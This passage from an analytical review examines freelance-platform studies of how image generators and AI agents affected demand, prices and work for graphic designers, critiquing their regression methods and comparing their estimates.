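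Some high earners would also have slowed down without any new technology, because people with large past earnings have often just had a good year. To allow for this, the regression needs a separate term for the before-and-after change among high earners in the control group. Hui and colleagues don't mention or report one. If they left it out, part of the extra loss among successful designers could be an ordinary slowdown.

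Skilled freelancers may also have changed fields. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, studied a large freelance platform before and after ChatGPT's release and found that the freelancers who moved into programming were mainly those with better ratings and higher revenue per bid. Because Hui and colleagues knew freelancers' occupations only as of April 2023, any skilled writers who had moved by then would be missing from the treated group, and those who remained might be those who adapted least. Something similar could have happened among designers, but neither study has comparable evidence on them.

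Later data from Upwork partly support Hui, Reshef and Zhou's view. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 freelancers from 2021 to March 2026. They predicted demand for each freelancer from the text, credentials and reputation on the profile, and accounted for a separate trend among freelancers with strong profiles across all occupations. After ChatGPT's release, the advantage of a strong profile shrank by about 6% more in the occupations most exposed to AI than in unexposed ones, and by about 10% more in the final year. Demand also shifted towards cheaper freelancers in exposed occupations, though this became statistically significant only in the final year.

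The result on prices is more informative than the one on profiles. Strong profiles mostly belonged to freelancers who were already busy (the correlation with earlier demand is 0.71), and Siddiq and Zhang measured demand as ln(1 + contracts), which behaves much like the IHS. An equal percentage loss for everyone would therefore narrow the gap between strong and weak profiles in their data too. But charging a high price was almost uncorrelated with having a strong profile (0.07), so the move towards cheaper freelancers does not simply follow from the result on profiles and is separate evidence that price came to matter more. Because their measure of exposure covers language models, not image generators, the result supports the price explanation for writers and translators but does not show whether the same thing happened to designers.

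## Do other studies of image work find the same?

Two other studies used data from freelance platforms to measure how image work changed after the summer of 2022. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found a much larger fall than Hui and colleagues did, while Liu, Xu and their coauthors found no significant change. Both teams counted jobs posted by clients rather than jobs won by freelancers.

### A 17% fall in job posts

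Demirci and colleagues collected every job post on a large, unnamed freelance platform from July 2021 to July 2023. Clients there tag each post with the skills they want, such as Photoshop or Excel. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to find tags that often appear together, and sorted the posts into fields. Their treated group was graphic design and 3D modelling, and their control group was data entry, audio services and video services. They kept only fixed-price jobs, which were about 80% of the posts.

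Demirci and colleagues counted the weekly posts in each field and in each of 61 countries, took logarithms, and ran a difference-in-differences regression with 20 July 2022 as the cut-off. Posts for image work fell by 17% relative to the control group over the following year. They report the same figure in the version published in *Management Science* in 2025. In the February 2024 draft, they also found falls of 18.5% for graphic design and 15.6% for 3D modelling.

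When they ended the comparison at ChatGPT's release, the fall was 13%. They attribute the difference to the gradual adoption of image generators. Another possible reason is that their graphic design field includes a lot of web work. HTML, PHP, WordPress and website design are among its ten most common tags, and ChatGPT can help with all of them. The 13% figure therefore better isolates the effect of image generators.

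Two checks support the result by making it less likely that a decline was already under way. Image posts and control posts moved together before July 2022, and a pretend release date in January 2022 gave an estimate close to zero (−0.005).

The draft overstates its other checks, though, by describing the results of three alternative methods as significant and comparable. A negative binomial model, which works with counts directly, gives a fall of 12%, and reweighting the control group to resemble the treated group gives 16%. The third method, which allows the effect to vary over time and between fields, gives a fall of 10% that is significant only at the 10% level, and almost no change for 3D modelling.

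The estimate is also imprecise. The regression has 32,940 observations, but they come from only five fields, and Demirci and colleagues clustered their standard errors by field. With five clusters, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of the usual two, so it runs from roughly 5% to 28%. Even that range is approximate, because clustered standard errors are unreliable with so few clusters.

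The fall in 3D modelling posts is hard to attribute to image generators. Common tags on these posts include AutoCAD, building architecture and Solidworks, a program for designing machine parts. The image generators of 2022 could draw a convincing living room but could not produce a model with correct dimensions. If posts for this work fell almost as much as posts for graphic design, something else was probably reducing demand too. The Decoder suggested the crisis in the games industry as a cause. Judging by the tags, a slowdown in construction would fit at least as well, but the draft tests neither explanation.

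### How graphic design gained share while its posts fell

The draft also shows graphic design growing from 22.2% to 24.3% of all posts after image generators came out. The number of design posts could still have fallen, because the whole platform was shrinking. If a platform went from 100 posts a week, 22 of them for graphic design, to 70 posts, 17 of them for design, the number of design posts would fall by 23% while their share rose from 22% to 24%. On the real platform, writing fell from 10.0% to 7.9% of posts after ChatGPT's release, and software and web development fell from 35.3% to 33.7%, which left a larger share for everything else.

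The 17% comes from a comparison with only data entry, audio and video. But the shares of those fields also rose, by very different amounts. The table uses the draft's figures for before and after 20 July 2022.

| Field | Share before | Share after | Relative change in share | Change in average log posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic design | 22.15% | 24.29% | +10% | −0.36 |
| 3D modelling | 5.45% | 5.95% | +9% | −0.32 |
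| Data entry | 8.45% | 8.82% | +4% | −0.25 |
| Audio services | 0.87% | 1.06% | +22% | −0.07 |
| Video services | 2.86% | 3.63% | +27% | −0.14 |

The last column reproduces the main result. The average log number of posts fell by 0.34 in the two image fields and by 0.15 in the three control fields. The difference of 0.19 corresponds to a 17% fall relative to the control fields.

The shares imply a much smaller fall. Graphic design posts fell by about 14% relative to video posts and 10% relative to audio posts, but rose by 5% relative to data entry posts. Data entry accounts for about two thirds of the control group's posts, so if we add up all the posts in each group, image work fell by only about 1% relative to the control group.

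The regression gives 17% because it weights every field and every country equally. Audio counts as much as data entry, which has eight to ten times as many posts, and a country with a few posts a week counts as much as the platform's largest market. Weighting the fields equally alone raises the fall from 1% to about 7%.

The logarithm also distorts the comparison. The regression keeps the weeks in which a country had no posts in a field, so it most likely uses ln(1 + *y*), which understates changes in small numbers. Suppose that posts fall by 30% in every field. In a country that had 20 graphic design posts a week, the number falls to 14, and ln(1 + *y*) falls by 0.34. If the same country goes from one audio post every week to one in seven weeks out of ten, the average falls by only 0.21. The regression would show a 12% decline in design relative to audio, although both fields lost the same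 share of their posts. The distortion is greatest for audio, the smallest field, but it may be one reason why the negative binomial model gives 12% instead of 17%.

The 17% is an average over fields and countries, and it does not mean that one in six image jobs disappeared from the platform. It also depends heavily on the control group. Comparing designers with video editors exaggerates designers' losses if demand for video was growing for unrelated reasons in 2022, while comparing them with data entry clerks understates them if data entry was declining for unrelated reasons. The video field also includes some treated work, since "graphic design" and "2D animation" are among its most common tags. In the draft, Demirci and colleagues report alternative control groups for their ChatGPT estimate but not for the one on image generators.

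### A null result from similar data

Liu and colleagues mainly studied ChatGPT, but an appendix to their paper covers image work. Their data run from September 2021 to August 2023 and contain 1.6 million posts with 2,719 different skill tags. Demirci and colleagues had 1.4 million posts, after some exclusions, and 2,712 tags. The two datasets may well come from the same platform, although neither paper names its platform.

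Liu and colleagues divided the posts much more finely, into submarkets of jobs that require similar skills. They compared what seem to be about 200 image-related submarkets with submarkets whose skills have relatively little to do with language models. They started the "after" period in July 2022 and ended it in November to keep ChatGPT out of the comparison.

The estimated effect on job posts is −0.0021, with a standard error of 0.0402 and a 95% confidence interval from about −8% to +8%. The 2.1% fall in jobs that Hui and colleagues reported is well inside this interval, and so is the 6% fall that their figures imply when converted to an ordinary percentage. A 17% fall by November 2022 is far outside it, as is the 13% fall that Demirci and colleagues found for almost the same months. However, the 13% estimate also has a wide interval, from about 2% to 22%, which overlaps with this one, so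 the two studies disagree less than their main figures suggest.

The number of bids and the number of bids per job did not change significantly either. The total value of completed contracts fell by about 14%, but the interval runs from a 34% fall to a 13% rise, so the result is consistent with both a serious loss of income and no loss.

Liu and colleagues suggested that image generators may not yet be general-purpose or powerful enough to influence a wide range of jobs. Their estimate is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion, since it cannot rule out an 8% fall. It also covers only the first five months, and few people had access to the tools for most of July.

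They then ran a second comparison, with ChatGPT's release as the cut-off and data up to August 2023. Image posts fell by about 5%, with an interval from −11% to +1%. The "before" period includes July to November 2022, when image generators were already available. The estimate therefore measures only the additional change after ChatGPT's release, not the total effect of image generators over the first year, and any earlier loss makes it smaller.

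### Why do the three estimates differ?

| | Hui and colleagues | Demirci and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Jobs started per freelancer | Fixed-price posts per field and country | Posts per submarket |
| Control group | All other fields except writing | Data entry, audio and video | Submarkets less related to language models |
| Cut-off | April 2022 | 20 July 2022 | July 2022 |
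| End of data | Probably April 2023 | July 2023 | November 2022 |
| Estimated change | −2.1% (about −6% as an ordinary percentage) | −17% | −0.2% |

Job posts can fall more than contracts, because most posts never lead to a contract. Someone with a vague idea for a logo may never have hired a designer, and is also likely to be satisfied with a free picture from an image generator. If such clients were the first to stop posting, the number of posts would drop sharply while designers lost few contracts. Fixed-price jobs may also be easier to replace than hourly ones, which often involve longer client relationships.

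This cannot explain the gap between the two studies of posts. The length of the follow-up cannot explain it either, because Demirci and colleagues still found a 13% fall when they ended their analysis at ChatGPT's release. The grouping of jobs is a more likely reason. Demirci and colleagues put all graphic design into one field, whereas Liu and colleagues gave each of their many submarkets equal weight. If image generators took work mainly from a few large submarkets, such as logos and simple illustrations, the average over all submarkets would hardly move. The two studies also use different control groups, and the shares in the draft show how much that can matter.

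The studies agree less than some summaries suggest. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report double-digit declines in graphic design and 3D modelling jobs after the release of image generators, and treat the image test as evidence that the results for writers are robust. The double-digit figure comes from one regression with five fields. Liu and colleagues found no similar decline on what may be the same platform.

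None of the three studies shows what clients did after they stopped posting jobs. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of company spending on AI and labour, points out that research on freelance platforms does not observe the firms that post the jobs. A client who stopped posting may have bought a Midjourney subscription or may have cut the marketing budget.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The data in all three studies end by August 2023, and later research provides much less evidence about designers. In June 2025, Upwork released an analysis of more than 130 categories of work, including design. According to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025), freelancers who did at least a quarter of their work in coding earned 11% more for the same jobs than in November 2022. Upwork has a commercial interest in reassuring freelancers, and a gain for coders is little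 evidence of how illustrators fared. Latif's survey of freelancers in Nairobi, in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (2026), covers writing, virtual assistance, transcription and web development, but not design.

The most detailed recent accounts from designers come from Bangladesh. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 online freelancers between May and August 2025, 11 of them in design and media. Ten of the 11 used AI tools in their own work, and seven said AI was replacing freelance work. One designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI could now make one in 15 minutes at most.

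Several freelancers described falling prices. One had moved from graphic design to academic writing because so much basic design work had disappeared. He said the freelancers he knew used to have an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but people now charged one, two or three. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and then AI and template sites such as Canva. Another freelancer said clients justified lower offers by telling her, "I can do this with AI, too."

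These interviews cannot show how common such experiences are. Hasan recruited people through personal contacts and Facebook groups, 25 of the 30 were students, and only three described price pressure directly. But the interviews point to a kind of loss that would not appear in counts of posts and contracts. If clients order as many logos as before but pay half as much for each, designers' income halves even though the number of jobs is unchanged. Hui and colleagues found no significant price cuts among better freelancers in the first months, so any fall in prices probably came later or mainly affected cheap, simple work.

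The work itself may also be changing. A graphic designer told Hasan that many clients now generate an idea with AI and send it as the brief, which she then has to redo. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) argues that clients increasingly pay freelancers to check and correct AI output, and pay less for this than they once did for original work. Its detailed examples are translation and programming, so the argument is plausible for design, but only a few interviews support it there.

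### How much better have the tools become?

The image generators of 2022 could only produce pictures, but current AI agents can open a client's files, use several programs and deliver a finished project. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how well they do this on 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

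In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on an update to the index. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a rate of 41.3% for the company's newest model, compared with 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Some of this progress comes from a better test setup. In the July evaluation, a second agent acted as a demanding client and sent poor work back for revision, and Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. In 2025, the agents spent an average of $2.34. But clients can use the same setup, and $150 is less than the median cost of having a person do the project.

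Much of the index is visual work. Its categories come from Upwork and do not separate visual projects from the rest, but the largest include video and animation, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development and architecture. Audio is the main large category that is not visual. The agents' few successes in 2025 included advertisements and logos, the kind of small design job that image generators had threatened first. Their failures included childlike drawings made of basic shapes and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. They did especially badly at architecture and game development, where they could not check their own visual work.

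Anthropic gives one figure for all projects, so the rate for visual work alone could be higher or lower than 41.3%. An automation rate measures what agents can do, not how many clients use them instead of hiring a designer. The index also leaves out projects that require contact with the client, although discussing a brief and revising drafts are a large part of many design jobs.
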